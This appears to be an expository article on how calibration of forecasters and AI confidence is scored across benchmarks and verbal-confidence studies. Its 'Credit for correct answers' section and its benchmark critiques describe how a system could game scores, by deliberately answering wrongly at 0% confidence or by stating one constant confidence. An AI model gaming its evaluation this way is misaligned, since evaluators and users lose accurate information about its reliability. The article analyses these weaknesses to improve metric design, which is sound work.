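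Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, goes further and argues that refinement depends on the data and not on the forecaster. Two calibrated forecasters with the same evidence should give the same forecasts, so comparing their refinement makes sense only if their evidence differs. His argument assumes that a forecaster responds differently to every different piece of evidence. Forecaster A gives the same answer whatever it reads, so this assumption excludes the kind of forecaster that testers want to catch. But he is right that low resolution may come from uninformative evidence rather than a poor forecaster. Comparing forecasters on the same questions, within each event type, helps to show which is the cause.

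But a tester who uses types has to think of the right ones. Forecaster A passes if all the types have the same base rate, though its Brier score is still 0.24. On a list that pairs every statement with its negation, a constant forecast of 50% passes on every topic, but its Brier score is 0.25 and its skill is 0. Proper scores are therefore better at detecting ignorance in general, and types are needed to find where a forecaster fails.

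### Credit for correct answers

When a system rates its own answers, the base rate $b$ is its accuracy, so it can change the base-rate uncertainty $b(1-b)$ by changing its answers. A system that picks one of four options at random and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. A system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence gets a worse score, 0.24, even though it is right far more often. A system that deliberately answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence reduces the uncertainty to zero and gets a perfect Brier score. Its skill score is then zero divided by zero, and its AUROC is undefined because it has no right answers.

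The reward that Damani and colleagues use, one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty, avoids this, but the balance between the two parts matters. If the Brier penalty has weight $w$, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p-w\,p(1-p).$$

With $w=1$, this never falls as $p$ rises. With $w=2$, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the system would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer, which scores 0. Any weight above 1 rewards deliberately wrong answers in this way when questions are hard enough.

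Even with the right balance, training may not reach the behaviour that has the highest reward. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, the combined reward lowered the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7%. A separately trained language model also had an ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC was better (0.78 against 0.67), as was its Brier score (0.15 against 0.17).

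Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for such shortfalls. A model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. They prove that if it states one value 99% of the time, the total training signal is at most 2% of the difference between the best and worst expected rewards. They therefore first prepare the model with examples that have more varied confidence values. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). On a question the model gets right 30% of the time, correct answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, which still average 30% across all its answers. This preparation improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five training methods they tried.

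### Calibration measures that reward the truth

Since 2024, researchers have tried to repair calibration measures. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by reporting them. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that existing calibration measures are far from truthful, except for proper scoring rules, if those count as calibration measures.

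Their example has events in blocks of three. The first event in each block is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about four, so the honest forecaster gets a small calibration error. A dishonest one can avoid it:

1. It says 50% for the coin toss.
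2. If the coin lands heads, it says 50% for the second event, which it knows won't happen, and 100% for the third.
3. If the coin lands tails, it says 0% for the second event and 50% for the third, which it knows will happen.

Exactly half of its "50%" events happen, so its calibration is perfect. Its Brier score is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability it believes. Haghtalab and colleagues want a measure that also approaches zero as events accumulate if the forecaster states the right probability. The Brier score doesn't do this, since a forecaster who says 50% for a fair coin scores 0.25 however many tosses there are. Haghtalab and colleagues propose computing an existing measure on random selections of the events and averaging the results. A forecaster then can't tell which of its past errors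 will count, so it gains little from making opposite errors to cancel them. An honest forecaster's score is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Hartline and colleagues removed that factor for forecasts made all at once. Their measure draws a threshold $q$ at random between 0 and 1 and puts the forecasts into two groups, below $q$ and at or above it. It is the average over $q$ of

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{p_i<q}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{p_i\ge q}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

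If the outcomes are independent, chance adds the same expected amount to this score whatever probabilities the forecaster reports, because the variances of independent outcomes add up in the same way however they are grouped. The rest of the expected score is zero for an honest forecaster, so reporting dishonestly cannot improve the expected score.

For most thresholds, B's two kinds of forecast fall into different groups, with errors of 30 and 40 statements, which gives (900 + 1,600) / 1,000,000 = 0.0025. For the other thresholds, both kinds fall into the same group and their errors partly cancel. The table compares this measure with the ECE and the Brier score.

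| Measure | Truthful? | Approaches 0 for calibrated forecasts? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | No | Yes, with fixed forecast values | 0 | 0.07 |
| Brier score | Yes | No | 0.24 | 0.1105 |
| Hartline and colleagues' measure | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.0023 |

A still ranks first on the new measure. Because the measure is truthful, B can't expect to improve its score by hiding information, but the measure doesn't penalize A for having no information.

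Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, look for a measure that also limits how much users can lose by acting on the forecasts. They prove that no measure can combine this limit with truthfulness and a small error for correct forecasts in every situation, although one of their measures comes close when small random disturbances affect the true probabilities. They count users' losses relative to the best constant forecast, so A's users lose nothing by this standard.

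Qiao and Zhao also compare random selection with multicalibration, since both check forecasts on many subsets of the events. Whether such a check catches A depends on the subsets. About 60% of the statements in a large random subset are true, so A passes there too, but it fails on a subset of hard statements, where its probabilities are 30 points too high.

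## What do current AI benchmarks reward when they score numerical confidence?

Most benchmarks that ask AI systems for a confidence number reward a number close to the system's overall accuracy, whether or not it helps users tell right answers from wrong ones. On some, a system that always gave the same well-chosen number would beat every published calibration score. Few benchmarks report calibration separately by topic or language, and those that do show much larger calibration errors on some types of question than on others.

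### How Humanity's Last Exam scores confidence

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, HLE, of 2,500 expert-written questions in more than a hundred subjects. HLE prompts the system to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. A second language model compares the answer with the key and extracts the confidence score, recording 100% if the system gave none.

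The score is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, a relative of the ECE that squares the gaps before averaging them:

$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}$$

*AssertBench* (2025), a test of self-assertion in language models, includes code for this metric. The code sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into groups of 50, instead of dividing the probability scale into equal bins.

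With groups like these, even a forecaster who always states the base rate gets a small error. If every answer has the same confidence, sorting can't put them in order, so each group is an arbitrary sample whose accuracy differs from the overall accuracy by chance. For a system that always states its own accuracy $a$, groups of $m$ answers give an RMS error of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}.$$

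At 55% accuracy, this is about 7 percentage points with groups of 50 and 5 with groups of 100.

Scale Labs' current leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks systems by accuracy and lists calibration error beside it. The last column below is calculated for groups of 50.

| Position | Accuracy | Published calibration error | Error if the system always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 7 |
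| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 7 |
| 20 | 20.3% | 34 | 6 |
| 55 | 2.7% | 89 | 2 |

The lowest error among the 53 entries that have one is 20, so each of them would have scored better by giving its own overall accuracy as its confidence every time. A system wouldn't need to know its accuracy precisely, because any constant confidence within about 18 points of it would still give an error below 20.

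The second entry's confidence is clearly closer to its accuracy than the first entry's, but the leaderboard has no Brier score or AUROC, so readers can't tell whether the 20 comes from a system that recognises its mistakes or from one that states moderate confidence in everything. Scale Labs explains good calibration as an average confidence similar to the system's accuracy. This is the weaker condition, which a system can meet by giving the same well-chosen confidence for every answer.

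Phan and colleagues treat a high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, meaning confident false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error can be completely unrelated to hallucination. If two models state 0% confidence in every answer, the one that is always right has a calibration error of 100%, and the one that is always wrong has an error of zero.

### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

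Humanity's Last Exam was designed to use questions that the models of the time couldn't answer. Contributors tried each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers.

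This procedure makes accuracy low by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, but it also distorts calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, and 200 of them are wrong. If a tester keeps only those 200 questions and the model answers them as before, its calibration error is 80 points. Dawid's rule prohibits this kind of selection, because the tester may not use the outcome to choose which cases to check.

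The first published results are therefore weak evidence about the calibration of the models used as filters. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 2.7% and a calibration error of 89, and o1 had an accuracy of 8.0% and a calibration error of 83. These scores are now outdated, and newer systems were not used to choose the questions. But newer systems may share some of the older models' mistakes. If so, the filter also selected questions on which the newer systems are unusually overconfident.

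Phan and colleagues report accuracy for eight groups of subjects, but calibration only for the whole test and for the questions without images. The most accurate model in the paper, o3-mini, was right on 13.4% of text-only questions, with accuracy ranging from 5.2% in the humanities to 18.6% in mathematics. If it had given 13.4% confidence on every question, it would have been 8 points overconfident in the humanities and 5 points underconfident in mathematics. Splitting a very hard test by subject barely exposes such a constant forecaster, because accuracy is low in every subject. The split would be more useful for today's leading systems, whose accuracy leaves room for larger differences between subjects.

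Errors in the answer key also affect measured calibration. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. If all of the 15.4% were faulty, a system that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would get a calibration error of about 16. It could improve its score by giving 85% confidence instead, because about 85% of the key would be correct. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), who produced the corrected version HLE-Verified, warn that faulty questions can bias results and distort comparisons between models. The Center for AI Safety maintains another revised version, HLE-Rolling. Its September 2026 release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a constant confidence level that suited the old questions would be too high for the new ones.

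### Brier scores on the same questions

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on HLE in more ways than the leaderboard does. Its prompts told the model that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses a stated penalty, and declining to answer earns 0. The results below are averages over penalties of 10 points or more. AUARC is the average accuracy of the answers that remain as a tester discards more and more of the least confident ones.

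| Model | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.424 | 0.429 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.332 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.774 | 0.049 |

GPT-5-nano has the best Brier score of all ten models, but stating 50% confidence in every answer would have scored better, at 0.25. It beats Gemini-3-Flash largely because it states lower confidence on a test where most answers are wrong. Gemini-3-Flash was right on at least 39% of the questions, since the ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. Its AUARC is also three times as high as GPT-5-nano's, so a user who kept only the most confident answers would do much better with Gemini-3-Flash.

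The points system gives a similar result. With a penalty of $\lambda$, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

or 91% for a penalty of 10. The models almost never declined to answer, and they lost heavily. Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the rule for them, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. This helped all ten models, but all ten still ended below zero, because many of the answers above the threshold were wrong. The best result was −0.004, from GPT-5-nano. A system that always said 50% would have had every answer discarded and scored 0, beating them all.

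That result makes sense for a user who faces such penalties, since nobody should act on these answers without a better way to tell which are right.

### General knowledge and local knowledge

Researchers have built versions of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one correct answer each, in several languages. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one, KoLasSimpleQA, which covers nine languages, including Arabic and Vietnamese. The prompt asks for the system's best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The metric is the ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal bins.

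Jiang and colleagues calculated it separately for two types of question, which they defined by counting links between language editions of Wikipedia. Topics with articles in many languages, such as the capital of Lombardy, count as general knowledge, while those with an article in only one language, such as the founder of a small Thai political party, count as specific to that language. This is a good way to define event types for a test because it doesn't depend on any model's answers or confidence.

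Across 12 models, the average ECE was 0.13 on general questions and 0.50 on language-specific ones. The table shows five models that rarely declined to answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, with each question type weighted by its number of questions (1,306 general and 841 language-specific). The constant in the last column is each model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, general | Accuracy, specific | ECE, general | ECE, specific | ECE within types | ECE within types, constant |
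|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91% | 30% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 29% | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 23% | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 23% | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 14% | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

DeepSeek-V3's confidence was accurate to within 6 points on general knowledge but off by 51 points on local knowledge, so a test of general knowledge alone would have missed the larger error. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the gap is large enough that newer systems should be checked too.

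Scoring general and local questions separately also penalizes the constant forecaster, whose ECE rises from 0 to between 0.18 and 0.29. That is still better than the ECE of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B using their own stated confidences. A forecaster who learned only two numbers for DeepSeek-R1, 91% for general questions and 30% for local ones, would get a perfect score.

Jiang and colleagues also translated the questions into English before asking them. Average ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.06 on general questions, but only from 0.50 to 0.48 on local questions. Most of the error on local questions therefore comes from their subject matter rather than their language. A benchmark that compared languages by translating one set of general questions would not detect this error.

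### The same questions in different languages

Language matters for some models even when the questions stay the same. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of small open models on MMLU in English and in human translations into 14 other languages. They measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, so the results may not apply to numbers that a chatbot states in its answer.

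| Model | ECE, English | Average ECE, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 0.046 | 0.231 |
| DeepSeek | 0.091 | 0.262 |
| Qwen3 | 0.121 | 0.137 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 |
| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 |

LLaMA3 is the best calibrated of these models in English but five times worse in other languages. Qwen3, trained on text in 119 languages, has almost the same error in English as in other languages. The gap is 0.016, compared with 0.055 for its predecessor Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29 languages. This suggests that training on more languages helps, though the two models differ in other ways.

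The published accuracies also let us compare each model's confidence with a constant forecast. LLaMA3 was right on 42.5% of questions, averaged over all 15 languages. If it had always stated 42.5% confidence, it would have been off by an average of 7.9 points per language, compared with 22.2 points for its actual confidence. The constant would have been worse only in English and Yoruba. For Aya, a constant would have been off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 26.4 for its actual confidence. Aya's Brier score is also worse than 0.25 in every language, so it would have scored better by always saying 50%.

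Accuracy in most of the 15 languages was within 10 points of the average, so splitting the results by language does little to reveal that a constant confidence is uninformative. A tester who looked only at the ECE for each language might therefore prefer the constant to either model. But the constant would have an AUROC of 0.50 in every language, while LLaMA3 reaches 0.80 in English and averages 0.64 in the others.

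### Do opposite errors cancel in practice?

In the published splits, a model's confidence mostly errs in one direction. Such errors don't cancel when a tester pools the question types, the way overconfidence on one type and underconfidence on another could, but a large number of easy questions can dilute them. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested were far too confident on local knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 29% of those questions, so underconfidence could have contributed at most 0.29 to its ECE of 0.51. Zhou and colleagues found that Aya was overconfident in both English and other languages, and that LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English but underconfident in other languages.

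LLaMA3's results in Chinese look like an exception. Its accuracy was 23.1%, so underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.231, but its reported ECE is 0.419. If that figure is right, much of its confidence must have been too high. However, a Brier score of 0.196 is compatible with such a large ECE only if the confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, and an AUROC of 0.51 makes that very unlikely. At least one of the ECE, Brier score and AUROC figures is probably wrong.

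Errors on different question types can cancel out in an overall score, and this matters more as overall calibration improves. Once a system's "70%" answers are right 70% of the time overall, any error on one type must be offset by an opposite error on another. The systems in these comparisons were mostly too miscalibrated for this to matter much. The clearest example is the computer security questions that Fedorova and colleagues examined after correcting Qwen3-8B's confidence by topic. Developers who recalibrate their systems before release are likely to see more of these offsetting errors, which a single overall score won't show.

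### A forecaster who picks out the likely popes

Benchmarks that ask about future events have a similar weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibration can penalize useful forecasting. Its example is a set of 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95.

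The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since one cardinal in 100 wins. The second is not, because one of the five cardinals it gave 10% wins, and none of those it gave 0.5% do. The table also shows each forecaster's Brier score, and the ECE each would get if the tester separated the five front-runners from the rest.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | ECE within types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.019 |
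| 10% or 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.0085 | 0.010 |

The better-informed forecaster does better under both the Brier score and the split. The split is legitimate if the tester takes the list of front-runners from an outside source, such as newspapers published before the conclave. Without the split, the second forecaster could not get a perfect score. Only one cardinal can win, so the share of winners among the five front-runners is either 0% or 20%, even if 10% was the right probability for each of them.

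### Rare events and coin tosses

Paleka and colleagues also criticise averaging Brier scores over questions with different base rates. In their example, 50 questions are about rare events with a 5% base rate and 50 are about events with a 50% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate of the others. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but reduces its Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15. The skill columns below show how much each forecaster improves on stating the base rate for each type of event.

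| Forecaster | Brier, all questions | Skill, rare events | Skill, 50% events | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% every time | 0.199 | −1.07 | −0.20 | −0.63 |
| Base rate of each type | 0.149 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Better on 50% events | 0.099 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The overall Brier score ranks the fourth forecaster first, even though the third predicts every rare event perfectly. Averaging the skill within types, as Hamill and Juras recommend for weather forecasts, reverses the order. A user who worries about earthquakes needs the third forecaster, and one who follows close elections needs the fourth, so a benchmark that publishes only one average ranks the wrong forecaster first for one of them.

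Type averages also look skilled on this mix, with 0.149 against 0.199 for the overall base rate.

### ForecastBench's mix of questions

ForecastBench asks language models for probabilities of future events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others come from databases of figures such as share prices. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 questions:

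| Source | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, a database of armed conflicts | 3,220 | 50% |
| Four other data sources | 1,155 | 18% |
| Markets and forecasting platforms | 2,027 | 32% |

About two thirds of the benchmark's questions come from data sources, and Paleka and colleagues found that these questions follow only a few templates. Many ask whether conflict in a certain region will increase by some amount. If such increases are rare, a forecaster could do well on half of the benchmark by learning one low probability and giving it every time. A good overall score would then be weak evidence of skill at forecasting scientific discoveries, which fall in a category of only 259 questions. Separate results for each source would show how much of a score came from the templates.

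Other sets of forecasting questions have worse shortcuts. Some researchers generate questions from news articles after the events, and newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen when nobody expected it to. On one such set, Paleka and colleagues got over 80% accuracy from simple classifiers that exploited patterns in the questions. A forecaster could use those patterns as event types and give the average outcome for each type as its probability, without knowing anything about the news.

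Benchmarks can also reward gambling. Suppose an election will decide the answers to 100 questions, and each of the two candidates has an even chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster assumes that one candidate will win and answers every question with 0% or 100%. Its expected score is 0.50, twice as bad, but half the time it gets a perfect 0 and ranks first. If many forecasters gamble this way, one of them will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides all the results.

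They consider none of the common metrics sufficient and recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score. For a forecaster that does well on all of them, they want to know how much better informed it is than its rivals, measured for example by its profits on a prediction market. They also ask for results broken down by topic and by how far ahead the events are. Matching the human crowd isn't enough in their view, because a system that can search the web may find and copy the crowd's forecast.

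### FOReCAst and the crowd's probability

FOReCAst rewards something close to copying the crowd. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, built this benchmark from 2,256 resolved questions on Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. They tried asking models for a confidence number, but most models gave too few usable ones, so the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities that the models assigned to the words of their answers.

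Their version of the Brier score compares this confidence with a target based on the crowd, instead of with the outcome. If the crowd's final forecast gave probability $P$ to what actually happened, the target for a yes-or-no question is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\log_2(2P)}}.$$

The target is 50% if the crowd was undecided, 70% if it put 90% on the right answer, and only 73% if it was certain of the right answer. A forecaster who was certain and right would therefore lose points for overconfidence. Because the target never rises above 73%, a constant forecast of 50% scores at most 0.25, and at most about 0.05 on questions where the crowd leaned the right way.

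All 13 models scored worse than 0.25 on yes-or-no questions, with scores from 0.32 to 0.82. The 0.82 is hard to explain with the printed formula, because the crowd would have had to be confidently wrong almost every time. Yuan and colleagues may have scored that model against the outcomes instead. That would not change the comparison, since always answering 50% scores exactly 0.25 against outcomes.

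The results are broken down by question type (yes-or-no, date or quantity) but not by topic. The models, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, are very old, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores. Each model family also faced a different set of questions, depending on when its training data ended. The scores do illustrate why a results table should include a constant forecaster, since without one a reader could mistake 0.32 for a respectable score.

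### What newer tests have changed

Some recent work follows part of the advice from Paleka and colleagues, although not necessarily because of it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported the Brier score, the ECE and the effect on decisions together. Finlay and colleagues reported the Brier score and AUROC alongside the ECE when they trained models to state their confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The two statements refer to different events, the first that the model will solve the problem and the second that the answer it has just given is correct. When a benchmark collects confidence before the answer, that confidence can't be expected to distinguish a lucky attempt from an unlucky one at the same question.

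Other new tests have kept HLE's approach. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), released in September, asks models to prove results in theoretical computer science and to state a confidence between 0 and 1 while they write each proof. The event being forecast is that an automatic verifier accepts the proof. The test has 398 problems and uses HLE's RMS calibration error with a group setting of 40. If the verifier accepted half of a model's proofs, the model could get an error of about 7.5 points by stating 50% every time.

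HLE, KoLasSimpleQA and FOReCAst all publish their models' scores without a constant forecaster for comparison. Adding one would take almost no work, because its score can be calculated from the accuracy each benchmark already reports. Adding a type-average forecaster would require only the accuracy for each type, which HLE and KoLasSimpleQA also publish.

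## How can worded confidence such as "likely" be scored by event type?

Researchers have scored phrases such as "likely" by assigning each phrase a single probability or a spread of probabilities, or by asking readers for a forecast after they read the text. Under each method, a speaker who uses the same phrase for every event can still pass by choosing the right one. Scoring by event type is also difficult because people and language models may use "likely" for a higher probability in one subject than in another, so a gap in calibration between subjects doesn't always mean poor judgement.

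### One number for each phrase

In the simplest method, the tester replaces each phrase with a number from a table, usually based on a survey, and then calculates the ECE or Brier score. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people gave numbers for 41 phrases. The resulting values were 0.79 for "quite likely" and 0.11 for "quite unlikely".

A speaker can change its score by rewording, because the numbers for "quite likely" and "quite unlikely" don't add up to 100%. "The bill is quite likely to pass" counts as 79%, but "the bill is quite unlikely to fail" counts as 89%. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz) found that phrases built on "probable" meant the same as those built on "likely". "Possible" is the hardest word to assign a single probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and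 colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, reports that people use it for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

If the table gives "possibly" 42%, someone who says "possibly" about every claim is perfectly calibrated whenever 42% of the claims are true. If a different share is true, the speaker needs a different phrase. Forecaster A, which gave 60% to all 1,000 statements, could instead call them all "likely". If the tester counts "likely" as 65%, A's ECE is 0.05, still better than B's 0.07. Scoring the easy and hard statements separately raises A's ECE to 0.30, the same as when A used numbers.

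A tester could instead take each phrase's meaning from the speaker's own record. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence of a phrase as the share of answers containing it that are correct. If a model is right in 70% of the answers it calls "fairly certain", then "fairly certain" means 70% for that model. Every speaker, even one that only ever says "possibly", has an ECE of 0 on the answers used to calculate these percentages, so the tester has to measure calibration on new answers.

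### A spread of probabilities for each phrase

A single number hides the fact that people disagree about what a phrase means. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, therefore represent each phrase by a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Their version of the ECE works as follows:

1. Collect the numbers that people attach to each phrase and fit a curve to them.
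2. Divide the probability scale into bins, and spread each forecast over the bins in proportion to its phrase's curve.
3. In each bin, compare the average probability with the weighted share of events that happened, and average the gaps.

One proposal represents "maybe" as a wide curve centred on 50%, with density $6s(1-s)$ at probability $s$. About 30% of each "maybe" then counts as a forecast between 40% and 60%, and the rest counts as forecasts above or below that range.

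This makes it harder to pass by being vague. Suppose a speaker says "maybe" about everything and half of the claims are true. The share of true claims is 50% in every bin, but the bins cover probabilities from 0 to 1, so the error is

$$\int_0^1 |s-0.5|\;6s(1-s)\,ds=0.1875.$$

If "maybe" were treated as exactly 50%, the result would be 0. But the speaker can still get almost 0 by saying "fifty-fifty" instead, because people hardly disagree about what that means. The method penalizes vague words, and someone who always gives the same forecast can avoid that penalty by using a precise one.

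Wang, Lam and colleagues applied the method to radiologists, with each condition as an event type. They collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, each pair made on the same patient within 12 hours. They treated the phrases in the X-ray reports as forecasts and took the outcomes from the more detailed CT reports. The curves came from a survey of 142 radiologists. Radiologists were generally underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the researchers' correction replaced some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may".

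They also asked language models to choose a phrase for each answer. On science exam questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had an ECE of only 0.06 when each phrase counted as the average of its curve. But the model was right 66% of the time, and its Brier score of 0.22 was about what it would have gotten by giving every answer a 66% chance.

### Scoring the forecasts that readers make

In *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts people made after reading a model's text, instead of scoring its phrases. They turned a quiz question into a request for a paragraph on its topic and had a model write the paragraph. A reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to the quiz question's possible answers. The reader was told to ignore anything else they knew, because otherwise a well-informed reader could make a useless paragraph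 look good. The model counts as calibrated if its readers' forecasts are calibrated.

The researchers used the same idea to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model summarise them, giving high confidence to a claim found in 90% of the samples and low confidence to a rare one. They trained Llama on these summaries, then rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer. Both human and simulated readers made much better calibrated forecasts from its paragraphs than from those of a version trained only to be factually correct, and their accuracy was at least as good.

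A model that always expresses the same confidence can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), so Band and colleagues also checked the calibration curve. They found that their model conveyed a wide range of probabilities. The training reward, a proper scoring rule, also discourages constant confidence.

Someone who always says "possibly" can pass or fail this test, depending partly on how the tester combines readers' numbers. Suppose half of the claims are true and readers' numbers for "possibly" are scattered around 50% as in the "maybe" curve. The ECE is again about 0.19 if the tester scores each reader separately, but close to 0 if the tester averages the readers' numbers for each claim before scoring.

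*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used three small language models in place of human readers, who are expensive. Each model read an answer three times and estimated each time how confident it sounded. The researchers fitted a curve to the nine estimates, corrected its average, and had another model rewrite the answer using phrases whose curves were similar to the corrected one. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 58%.

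They argue that calibration isn't enough and add a score for single answers. The score is how far the outcome would shift the readers' curve, multiplied by how closely the readers agree. A confident wrong answer therefore gets a larger penalty if everyone understood it the same way. In one comparison, the average penalty for such answers was 2.93 when readers agreed and 0.49 when they didn't, although the answers they disagreed on also sounded less confident. The score therefore gives speakers a reason to be ambiguous. If half the readers take an answer as certainly true and the other half as certainly false, the penalty approaches 0 whatever the outcome.

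### What do language models mean by these words?

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model did this ten times without an explanation and ten times with one. The researchers compared the numbers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The models gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between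 models.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether a model's words preserve information. They gave a model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. Each model did this 150 times. The table shows how far the final number was from the original for some models. A speaker who ignores the number and always says "equally likely" would be off by 25 points on average.

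| Speaker | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| "Equally likely" every time | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 |

Four of the 19 models did worse than the constant phrase. Two are in the table, and the other two are Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Converting these models' words back into numbers may measure their confusion about the words more than their poor judgement about the events.

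*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, by Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Kejriwal, found a similar difference for "likely". Kejriwal (2026), in a Fortune article about the research, *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, says that a model might use the word for an 80% probability while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. According to Ballon (2026), in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, the researchers asked models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4.0 to assign probabilities to 17 phrases in dozens of scenarios, some of them in Chinese. The models differed significantly from people on 13 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4 was not consistently closer to people than the older GPT-3.5.

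If a chatbot is right about 80% of the claims it calls "likely", it is perfectly calibrated according to a table based on GPT-4's numbers, which puts "likely" at 80%, but 15 points underconfident according to one based on human readers, which puts it at 65%. The human table is better for a chatbot that talks to people because it shows how users will interpret the word.

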